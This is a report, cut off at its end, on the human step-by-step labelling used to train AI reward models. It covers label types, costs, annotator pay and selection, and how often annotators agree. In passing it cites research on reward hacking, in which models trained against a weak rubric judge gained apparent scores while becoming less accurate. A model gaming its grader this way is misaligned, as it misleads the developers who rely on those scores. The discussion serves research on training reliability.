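# Human feedback annotation for AI training: what labels cost, how annotators are motivated, and which examples are worth showing them

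## What human annotators do when an AI system is trained

Human feedback annotation is paid work in which people judge an AI system's writing so that a developer can use their judgements to train it further. Developers need this feedback because a large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

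Lambert describes three steps for turning such a model into a usable one. First, developers teach it to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's judgements of its answers and train a second model on those judgements. Finally, they adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The developer, or a firm working for it, pays people called annotators to make these judgements or to correct model outputs.

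Anyone who buys such judgements needs to know what each label costs, whether the annotator took care over it, and how much training on it improves the model. Careful work takes longer and so costs more, but even a careful label may barely improve the model if the example was badly chosen.

### One solution, three kinds of label

Take a small problem. Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 18 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 5 children. How many pencils does each child get? The answer is 6. Suppose a model writes this:

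1. Four boxes of 12 pencils make 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. After giving away 18, Maria has 48 − 18 = 40 pencils.
3. Shared among 5 children, that makes 40 ÷ 5 = 8 pencils each.

The mistake is in step 2, where the remainder should be 30. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step 2. An annotator could record any of the following.

| Kind of label | What the annotator compares | What the annotator records |
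|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | The final answer, 8, with the known answer, 6 | Incorrect |
| Step labels | Each step with what came before it | Step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect |
| Preference comparison | This solution with another that reaches 6 | The other one is better |

An outcome label covers only the final answer, and a program can produce the label at almost no cost when the right answer is known. A step label is a judgement that one step of a model's written solution is correct, incorrect or unclear. Research groups differ in how they label the steps after the first mistake. For most of the project described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators working for OpenAI stopped labelling a solution after its first mistake, so step 3 above would get no label. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato,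 Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators working for DeepMind marked the first major mistake, and the researchers counted that step and every later one as incorrect, because each label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct.

The middle category also lacks a consistent definition. Lightman and colleagues describe their "neutral" label as covering ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or one that is valid but a poor idea. Under the instructions their annotators followed, however, a step is neutral if it is correct but makes no progress towards the answer.

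In a preference comparison, an annotator judges which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. This doesn't require a known correct answer, so it works for a letter of condolence as well as for a sum. But the judgement doesn't show whether the annotator caught a subtraction error in one answer or merely preferred the wording of the other.

### From judgements to a score

Training a language model on feedback can take millions of scored answers, far more than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from human or machine judgements to score another model's outputs. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

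Comparisons contain no numbers, so something has to convert them. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every answer as having a hidden score r and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))

Suppose the faulty pencil solution, A, has a score of 0.5 and the sound one, B, has a score of 2.0. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives B an 82% chance of being chosen. Scores of 100.5 and 102.0 would give the same 82%, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

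A comparison shifts the reward model's scores less when the model already predicted the annotator's choice well. The size of the shift is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. In the example, this factor is 0.18 if the annotator prefers B. It would be 0.5 if the two scores were equal. With B ahead by 5 points, it would be under 0.01, and the label would change almost nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this effect "a form of implicit hard-example mining" and singles out pairs with similar scores. If the annotator correctly prefers A, the model has ranked the pair the wrong way round, and the factor rises to 0.82. A careless choice of A would shift the scores just as far in the wrong direction.

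For problems worked out in steps, developers have two other kinds of reward model. They train an outcome reward model (ORM) only on whether the final answer is right, and its score estimates the probability that a solution ends in a correct answer. They train a process reward model (PRM) on step labels, and it scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues rank whole solutions by multiplying a PRM's step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gave the three pencil steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score only about 0.06, because one low step score lowers the whole product.

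The usual test of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the top-scoring one. The share of problems with a correct answer measures how well the reward model picks solutions. Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and their PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. They also tested it on recent school and competition exams that could not have been in the underlying model's training data. With 100 solutions per problem, the PRM reached 72.9%, an ORM 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer 61.3%.

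In best-of-N, though, the tester checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by accident counts as a success.

### Why step labels carry more information

If the pencil solution had ten steps instead of three, the outcome label "incorrect" would leave ten places where the error might be. A reward model trained on such labels has to learn from many examples which kinds of step are associated with failure. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem and think it explains most of the PRM's advantage. It is worst on hard questions, where most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so another "incorrect" label adds little information. A step label gives the location of the error and shows that the steps before it were fine.

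For a flawless solution, step labels and outcome labels both indicate that everything is correct. When nobody knows the answer in advance, labeling steps up to the first mistake need not take annotators more effort than labeling the outcome, because they can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it.

The exam figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the ORM and the PRM were trained on different solutions, and the ORM's set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison, training smaller reward models on identical solutions and varying only the kind of label. Step labels produced better reward models at every size of training set. The large PRM supplied the labels in that experiment because collecting so many from people would have cost too much.

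Uesato and colleagues had earlier found hardly any difference between ORMs and PRMs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 14.8% of final answers were wrong when solutions were picked with an ORM and 14.1% when they were picked with a PRM. The two results are probably compatible. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, compared with some 75,000 in the OpenAI project, and Lightman and colleagues interpreted their own curves as showing that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels.

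A model can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days. He goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day, but then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a single day contains two days, and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Because 12 is the right answer, the outcome label is "correct", and training on this solution rewards the model for nonsensical reasoning. An annotator who checks each step would mark the error at the second sentence.

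Uesato and colleagues had annotators read solutions with right answers and count those that contained at least one wrong step. The share was 19.8% for a model trained on final answers alone and 11.4% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people, although the two models got nearly the same number of final answers right. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a step, and rises to 31.7% if one objection was enough. The best systems in the study all used a reward model and had shares below 5%.

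One of their results complicates the case for step labels. Their ORM was never trained on step labels, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to compute the answer, so the ORM ended up checking steps. They warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because bad reasoning in mathematics seldom leads to the right number. On yes-or-no questions, by contrast, random guesses are right half the time, and outcome labels would reward those correct guesses.

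### Who the annotators are, and how the work has changed

Annotation work began with simple, low-paid tasks. Boorghani's *Feeding the machine* describes crowd workers who earned pennies for labelling pictures of dogs and cats, and then workers on the data firm Scale AI's Remotasks platform, who drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created demand for people to rate chatbot replies, and those ratings were used to train reward models. Scale AI also took part in Lightman and colleagues' step-labelling project.

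By 2026 much of the work had moved to people with professional training. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes middlemen, including Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, who recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, four-fifths of them in the United States.

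Two developments lie behind this shift, the first of which is automatic checking. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert lists as the newest kind of training after the initial stage, a program replaces the annotator. It compares a final answer with the known one, or runs a piece of code against tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strong gains in mathematics and coding. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method requires a checkable answer. A program that compares only final answers will also pass the face-mask solution, because its answer of 12 matches the known one.

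The other development is the rubric, a written list of criteria for judging an answer. Nobody can run a test on a legal brief or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good one contains. That figure comes from Josh Dzieza's article *You Could Be Next*, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, and some grade other people's rubrics. Others use a rubric to grade a chatbot's answers or write an ideal answer that meets it, sometimes including every step of reasoning. Some projects accept and pay for only "stumpers", requests that the current model gets wrong, and one worker found these far harder to produce than they sound.

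*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations. That is an average of nearly ten criteria per conversation and about 185 per physician.

Once a rubric exists, a language model can use it to mark answers, so an hour of an expert's time covers many answers instead of one. The model can also repeat the same mistake across many answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against a language-model judge that marked answers by rubric, then had a panel of three stronger judges re-mark them. When the first judge was weak, much of the apparent improvement disappeared. For instance, the weak judge had given full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Training against better judges reduced the problem, but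 judges working without the rubric still sometimes rated the answers favoured under it as worse overall, and those answers had become more complete but less accurate.

Annotators still make preference comparisons for qualities that no list of criteria captures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) argues that simple rules often miss what people want, and presents a collection of 40 million comparisons. People verified part of the data, and language models extended it, guided by those human judgements. Rubric writing is also moving toward sharing the work between people and models. Chen and colleagues call the cost of having experts write every criterion prohibitive, and describe projects in which a language model drafts the rubric and the expert only corrects it.

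## What a step label costs

Most of the cost of a step label is the annotator's time. The buyer also pays for people who check the annotator's work, for labels that prove unusable, and for finding and teaching annotators before they have labelled anything. Put together, one usable step label costs

c = (w × t + v × r) / k + F / N

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Cost of one usable step label |
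| w | Cost of an hour of an annotator's work, including any fee to the firm that supplies the annotator |
| t | Hours the annotator spends on each label |
| v | Cost of an hour of a reviewer's work |
| r | Hours of review for each label, all rounds together |
| k | Share of the collected labels that the buyer keeps, between 0 and 1 |
| F | Fixed costs of recruiting, screening, instructions, training and pilot runs |
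| N | Number of usable labels in the whole project |

Suppose an annotator costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes for a label. Each label then takes $1 of annotator time. A reviewer who costs $45 an hour and spends 40 seconds on the label adds 50 cents, for a total of $1.50. If the buyer discards a quarter of the labels, each one kept costs $2. Fixed costs of $10,000 spread over 20,000 usable labels add another 50 cents, which brings the total to $2.50. A budget based only on the annotator's two minutes would cover 40% of that.

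Dividing by k assumes that discarded and kept labels cost the same. This is only roughly true, since an annotator may give up on a hard solution after a minute or an hour.

### Sixteen minutes a step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how long step labels take. It is a test for programs that check mathematical reasoning, built from 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the leading models of 2025 wrote solutions, and annotators hired through a firm called Turing judged every step. Labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step and 2.5 hours a solution.

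On average, an annotator needed 90 minutes to grade a solution, and reviewers needed another 63. The slowest solution took up to four hours. With 9.3 steps in the average solution, t comes to 9.7 minutes and r to 6.8 minutes, so review made up about two-fifths of the time. (The averages multiply out to 510 hours for 200 solutions, which fits the stated total only if the 63 minutes cover all three rounds.)

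Converting these hours to dollars requires a pay rate from another source. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of job advertisements, gives a median of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. The median varied widely by platform and was $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible. The table applies all three rates to the 153 minutes each solution took.

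| Hourly rate | Per step label | Per solution | All 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37 | $10 | $94 | $18,900 |
| $90 | $25 | $230 | $45,900 |
| $114 | $31 | $291 | $58,100 |

These figures are illustrative and probably low. They use the annotators' pay rate for reviewers and include no markup for Turing. They also set k to 1, which is reasonable because Pandit and colleagues removed unsuitable solutions before annotators saw them.

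The table also leaves out fixed costs, which add more to the cost of each label in a small project. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, so the average annotator graded fewer than four solutions. Before that, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators and revised the instructions over several rounds. If each annotator had needed only two hours of paid preparation at $90 an hour, it would have cost $9,360, or about $5 per label. Spread over 800,000 labels, the same amount would add about a cent to each.

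### The million labels behind PRM800K

OpenAI's step-labelling project was on that larger scale. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 of those labels, which is why the dataset is called PRM800K. The share kept, k, was therefore about 0.74, so OpenAI collected about 1.36 labels for each one it used.

The discarded labels came either from problems that the researchers had planted to check the annotators or from tasks that an annotator couldn't complete. The planted problems provided evidence about who was working carefully, but they added nothing to the training data.

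OpenAI published neither its total spending nor its time per label, so nobody outside the company can fill in w or t. If the average label took one minute, the whole collection would have needed about 18,000 hours of work, which at $30 an hour would have cost more than half a million dollars. Each additional minute per label would have added the same amount again.

Hard2Verify's 16 minutes would be the wrong figure for this calculation because one of its steps may contain a whole case of a proof, while a step in PRM800K is a single line of text. In one PRM800K problem, about a fraction whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, the first two steps are "Let's call the numerator x" and "So the denominator is 3x-7". An annotator can check lines like these in seconds. The length of a step depends on the researchers and the model's output format, so a price per step means little without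 an example of a step.

### A project with a published budget

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) spent about $50,000 over two months on labels for 4,000 mathematics questions and 2,000 answers in *MathDebugger*, or about $8.33 an item. Their annotators were 30 graduate students in science and engineering, with 10 reviewers.

Each label here covers a whole question or a whole answer rather than a step, but the work resembles step labelling. The annotator solves the problem, decides whether the item is correct and, if it is not, finds the earliest mistake, names its type and writes a justification. Two more people then check the label, so at least three people looked at each item, at less than $2.80 per person.

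That $8.33 is also a price per usable item. The $50,000 paid for all the annotation, including work that Liang and colleagues later threw out because the annotator's accuracy had fallen below 90%, and items that contained several independent errors.

At $90 an hour, a Hard2Verify solution would cost about 28 times as much as a MathDebugger item. Some of the gap must come from pay, since few graduate students earn the rates listed in American job advertisements. Much of the rest comes from the type of problem. MathDebugger's problems are variations on school exercises and competition questions with short answers, while most of Hard2Verify's require a proof or another open-ended response.

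### Where the annotator stops

The easiest way to save an annotator's time is to end the task early, and Lightman and colleagues give cost as one reason for stopping at the first mistake. The time saved depends on where that mistake falls. In Hard2Verify, models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps, so stopping there would have spared annotators much of the second half of many solutions.

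Pandit and colleagues instead had annotators label every step. A step that relied on an earlier mistake, like step 3 of the pencil problem, counted as incorrect even if its own logic was sound, so once an annotator has found the first mistake, many of the later labels take little further thought.

Such labels take little time, so they lower the average cost. Working back from the percentages in the paper, 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error, and together they had 780 incorrect steps. If annotators had stopped at the first mistake in each solution, they would have kept 158 of those incorrect labels and lost the other 622, along with the labels for any later correct steps. At most 1,238 of the 1,860 labels would have remained. If nearly all the effort went into finding the first mistakes, the time per label would have risen from 16 minutes to about 25, even though the annotators would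 have done slightly less work. Cost per solution is therefore a safer measure than cost per label for comparing projects with different stopping rules.

For the *ToolComp* test, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had annotators follow a model as it answered questions with tools such as a search engine and a calculator. When the model took a wrong step, the annotator had to rewrite it, and the model then continued from the corrected version. This takes longer than clicking "incorrect", but it gives the developer a right step to pair with each wrong one. It also makes the labels on later steps more useful, because those steps no longer rest on an error. The project produced 1,731 step labels for 485 questions. The researchers and three trusted annotators then reviewed every example, and did so again for questions on which four leading models had all disagreed with the recorded answer.

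OpenAI had tried something similar and dropped it. In the first phase of the PRM800K project, annotators saw several possible next steps at each point, judged all of them, and could write their own if every option was bad. The solution then continued from one of the acceptable steps. The options were often repetitive, and annotators spent a lot of time on long, dull solutions. Some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks but made hardly any progress, and others needed constant correction. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. For the rest, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and used the stopping rule.

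### What the annotator has to work with

Annotators also work faster or slower depending on what they know about the problem. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI gave them the correct final answer but no worked solution. They thought the answer could help annotators clear up their own misunderstandings, but worried that a worked solution would bias them towards one route. Annotators who know the correct answer can also tell that a solution contains a mistake when its final answer is wrong.

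A proof may have no final answer to give annotators. Pandit and colleagues supplied the competition's official solutions and warned annotators that other approaches could be equally valid. Annotators could also use the internet, mathematical software and language models. An official solution probably saves the most time when the model took the same approach, because the annotator has to check any other argument from scratch.

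Liang and colleagues required annotators to solve each problem before judging the solution, using reference materials only as an aid. This takes longer than checking alone, but someone who has worked out the answer is presumably harder to mislead with a fluent but wrong one.

The cost of a step label also depends on how strictly "correct" is defined. In Hard2Verify, if a model cites a theorem, the annotator must confirm that the theorem's conditions are met and that the model has stated and applied its conclusion properly. If a model writes that a second case follows in the same way as the first, the annotator must check that it does. A single short sentence can therefore take a long time to verify. A project that asked only whether each line looked reasonable would pay for less annotator time but get weaker labels.

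### Why costs rise as models improve

An attentive adult can spot the nonsense in the face-mask solution, but two mistakes from Hard2Verify are much harder to spot. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about two polynomials but proved it for only one input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Every line of such a proof may be true, so the annotator has to work out which cases exist to notice that one is missing.

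There is some evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check one another's solutions. All three caught mistakes more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. The checkers were models, so this result doesn't directly measure how long a person takes. But the mistakes described above would slow a person down too, and by the end of 2026 developers were training stronger models than these.

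Better models also make fewer mistakes, which raises the price of finding one. If a share p of solutions contains an error, then

cost per error found = cost per solution / p

In Hard2Verify, p was 0.79, and each faulty solution took about 3.2 hours to find and check. If only one solution in ten had contained an error, the same time per solution would have come to about 25 hours for each faulty one, or $2,300 at $90 an hour. A stopping rule wouldn't help much, because an annotator still has to read a flawless solution to the end. When a program can compare the final answer with a known one, the developer can pick out wrong solutions beforehand and avoid most of this expense, but that isn't possible for proofs.

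Harder problems take more hours to label, and the hourly rate is higher too. Many people can check simple arithmetic, but 35 of the 52 annotators on Hard2Verify had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and people with that training can earn well elsewhere.

### What annotators earn

The highest rates come from job advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a much lower median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Rates vary almost as much by platform as by profession. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

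Advertised rates are often for roles with few places and no promised hours, and surveys of what workers actually receive show much lower earnings. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the median worker's $15 to about $13.60. A union's survey may attract workers with grievances, and this one covers more kinds of data work than expert annotation, so $15 is a better guide to the pay for ordinary data work than to what a mathematician earns for grading proofs.

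Even the $15 hourly rate can leave out unpaid work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man it calls John, who trained chatbots at that rate, slightly above the British minimum wage at the time. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his real rate to $11.25. The cost of instruction belongs in F in the formula, but here the annotator bore it instead of the buyer.

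Rates can also fall quickly. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour and soon afterwards offered them a new one at $16, according to Business Insider reporting cited in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025).

Mercor's total payments allow a rough check on the advertised pay. According to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, or less than three hours of work at $50 an hour, so many of these contractors must work part-time, earn less than the advertised median, or both.

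### What laboratories spend

AI companies seldom publish what they pay for human data, and most of the available totals are second-hand. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's guide, cites a 2025 Time magazine report that each major laboratory spent roughly $1 billion a year on it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Neither figure separates step labels from other human data, such as rubrics, preference comparisons and written answers.

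The suppliers' accounts provide firmer evidence. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, saw financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Time's estimate looks plausible, at least for the largest of these companies, given how much they paid this one supplier in six months.

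Mercor's revenue works out to about $3.4 million a day, less than the $4 million a day it was reportedly paying contractors in August. Either the business had grown since the spring or the larger figure is per working day. The two figures are not comparable enough to calculate Mercor's margin, but they suggest that most of what the laboratories pay goes to the contractors.

Computing costs far more than human data. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A human-data budget of $1 billion a year would be about a fortieth of that spending, annualized.

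Even very expensive step labels look affordable against budgets of this size. A dataset as large as PRM800K but made of olympiad proofs would cost about $27 million at $90 an hour, assuming Hard2Verify's time per step and OpenAI's rate of discarded labels. That is less than 3% of $1 billion. Staffing the project would be harder, because it would take nearly 300,000 hours of work, or about 150 people grading full-time for a year, all of them good enough to notice a missing case in a proof.

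## How reliable human step labels are

Two careful annotators can label the same step differently. Research groups disagree about what makes a step wrong, so some of the variation in step labels comes from the instructions rather than the annotators.

### What counts as a wrong step

At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution. They defined this as any step that stated something incorrect, even a small slip, or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. In the pencil problem, a model might write "Now I'll share all 48 pencils among the children" before Maria has given any away. That step contains no false arithmetic, but the model would have to undo it to solve the problem.

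OpenAI's instructions were stricter in one respect. To avoid a negative label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contain only computations that were easy to verify. A step that met these conditions got a positive label if it also made progress and a neutral one if it didn't. An annotator could therefore give a correct step a negative label because it contained too much arithmetic in one line.

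Under the Hard2Verify instructions from Pandit and colleagues, annotators reject any step that rests on an earlier mistake. An omission has no line of its own to mark, so if a proof leaves out a case, the annotator marks the line that states the conclusion and any later step that depends on it.

The table applies the three sets of rules to the pencil solution, with one line added at the start and another after the mistake.

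| Step | DeepMind | OpenAI | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to find how many pencils each child gets. | Correct | Neutral | Correct |
| 2. Four boxes of 12 pencils make 48. | Correct | Positive | Correct |
| 3. After giving away 18, Maria has 40. | Incorrect | Negative | Incorrect |
| 4. There are 5 children. | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| 5. Each child gets 40 ÷ 5 = 8 pencils. | Incorrect | No label | Incorrect |

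All three projects put the first mistake at step 3 and differ mainly over the later steps. Step 4 is true and doesn't use the faulty subtraction, so it is correct under the Hard2Verify rules. DeepMind labels it "incorrect" only because it comes after the mistake. A schoolteacher who gives marks for sound working after a mistake would accept step 5 as well.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions. Its annotators marked only the earliest error in each solution, because the researchers considered the correctness of later steps debatable. The labels therefore omit any further, unrelated mistakes. For *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had annotators label every step of solutions to science problems, because a single solution often contains several different errors.

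Some of these choices make little difference to the trained model. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions with neutral steps counted as correct, and then with them counted as incorrect. The share of problems for which their PRM picked a right answer changed by less than one percentage point.

How later steps are labelled probably matters more, because recent models often notice a mistake and correct it. PRM training usually assumes that every step after a wrong one is also wrong. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, about 15% of the total. PRMs were worse than ORMs at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. This is only partly the PRMs' fault, because some of the solutions recovered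 from a mistake but others reached the right answer by luck, and a PRM that rejects a lucky solution is doing what it was trained to do.

### Choosing the annotators

Even with clear rules, many people can't label steps accurately. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to find that mistake in at least three out of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 passed.

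Because the test had only four questions, someone who finds the right step half the time would still pass 31% of the time. The researchers therefore also had two annotators label the same solution for 20% of the training problems, and removed everyone whose agreement rate on these was below 75%. They lost 4 of the 21 annotators and 21% of the training labels, which they had already paid for. When they read the disputed solutions, they found that the removed annotators had usually been wrong.

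Before the main phase of the PRM800K project, OpenAI tested each annotator on 30 problems. Researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect, and annotators had to agree with them at least 75% of the time. If each problem counts as either right or wrong, a person who is right half the time has about a 0.3% chance of passing. The test is less effective at excluding people just below the standard, since someone who is right 70% of the time has a 28% chance of passing.

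Lightman and colleagues kept checking annotators' work throughout the main phase. In each of its ten rounds, they mixed 10 to 20 golden questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. They removed annotators whose results had declined too much and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest.

DeepMind's second check measured how well annotators agreed with one another, while OpenAI measured how well they agreed with the researchers. Golden questions can reveal a mistake that all the annotators share, which comparing annotators with one another cannot. But they work only if the researchers have labelled the problems correctly. OpenAI had at most about 200 such problems for the whole main phase, in a project that covered more than 100,000 solutions.

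Neither the pass mark nor the golden questions give an error rate for PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues don't report the annotators' average score or how often two annotators agreed. The 75% threshold is the lowest test score they would accept, so it doesn't imply that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Pandit and colleagues describe three rounds of review to settle disagreements in Hard2Verify, but don't report how many disagreements there were.

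The type of label also affects whether anyone can check it. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to find and rewrite the mistaken step, but had trouble explaining precisely what they wanted. Some annotators stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the model had followed a different valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to calculate agreement, because two people can correct the same step in different words.

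### How often annotators agree

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of steps are correct, two people who never read anything and always answer "correct" will agree every time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

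On DeepMind's training data, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The two figures are close because annotators could pick any step, or none, and so would rarely agree by chance. Both are somewhat too high because Uesato and colleagues had used the same doubly labelled solutions to remove annotators with low agreement. They expect the bias to be small, since most annotators fell into two distinct groups, one that agreed with others very often and one that agreed clearly less often.

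The picture is much worse for the solutions used to evaluate the finished models. All of these had the right final answer, and annotators had to decide whether every step was sound. They agreed 87% of the time, which sounds almost as good, but kappa was only 0.34. Working backwards, chance agreement must have been about 80%:

(0.87 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.34

Most of the solutions were fine, so two people who each approved 89% of them at random would have agreed about that often.

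Averaged over the ten models in the study, at least one annotator objected to 13.6% of solutions, but both objected to only 2.4%, so when one annotator found a mistake, the other usually hadn't. The lowest rate of reasoning errors for any model was 3.4%, and that figure comes entirely from solutions that one annotator accepted and the other rejected.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the final answer is correct. A solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear-cut mistake, but when the answer is right, the annotator has to decide whether there is any mistake at all.

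Agreement also falls as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three people had given the same answer. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous.

| Source of problems | Solutions judged sound | Solutions judged faulty |
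|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the task. A sound solution leaves only one answer to agree on, but three annotators who agree that a solution is faulty can still choose different steps.

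These percentages leave out the worst cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions, or roughly 46% when the discarded ones are included. Annotators said they became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to check someone else's solution. The researchers then gave them reference solutions, so agreement would presumably have been lower without them.

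Harder problems also produce more solutions that reach the right final answer despite a wrong step, the kind DeepMind's annotators found so difficult. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the harder Omni-MATH problems.

The most detailed figures outside mathematics come from *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test with 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions. The paper reports that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the rest, but its results for the nine subjects average about 81%, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Agreement was highest for inductive reasoning (92.1%) and lowest for mixed logical reasoning (72.0%).

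The LSR-Ben percentages are hard to compare with the others because the annotators didn't work independently throughout. When they disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasons and could change their own. If they still disagreed, they read one another's rebuttals and had a second chance to change their labels. The reported agreement appears to have been measured after this exchange. Discussion can raise agreement by correcting oversights, but also by leading hesitant annotators to give way to confident ones.

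| Labels | What annotators had to agree on | Agreement | Why it may look better than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, training | First wrong step (two people) | 92%, κ = 0.915 | Researchers removed annotators using the same solutions |
| DeepMind, evaluation | Whether every step is right (two people) | 87%, κ = 0.34 | Most solutions were sound |
| ProcessBench | First wrong step, if any (three people) | 66% | Researchers discarded about 30% of solutions |
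| LSR-Ben | First wrong step, if any (three people) | 76% or 81% | Annotators read one another's labels |

### When annotators agree and are wrong

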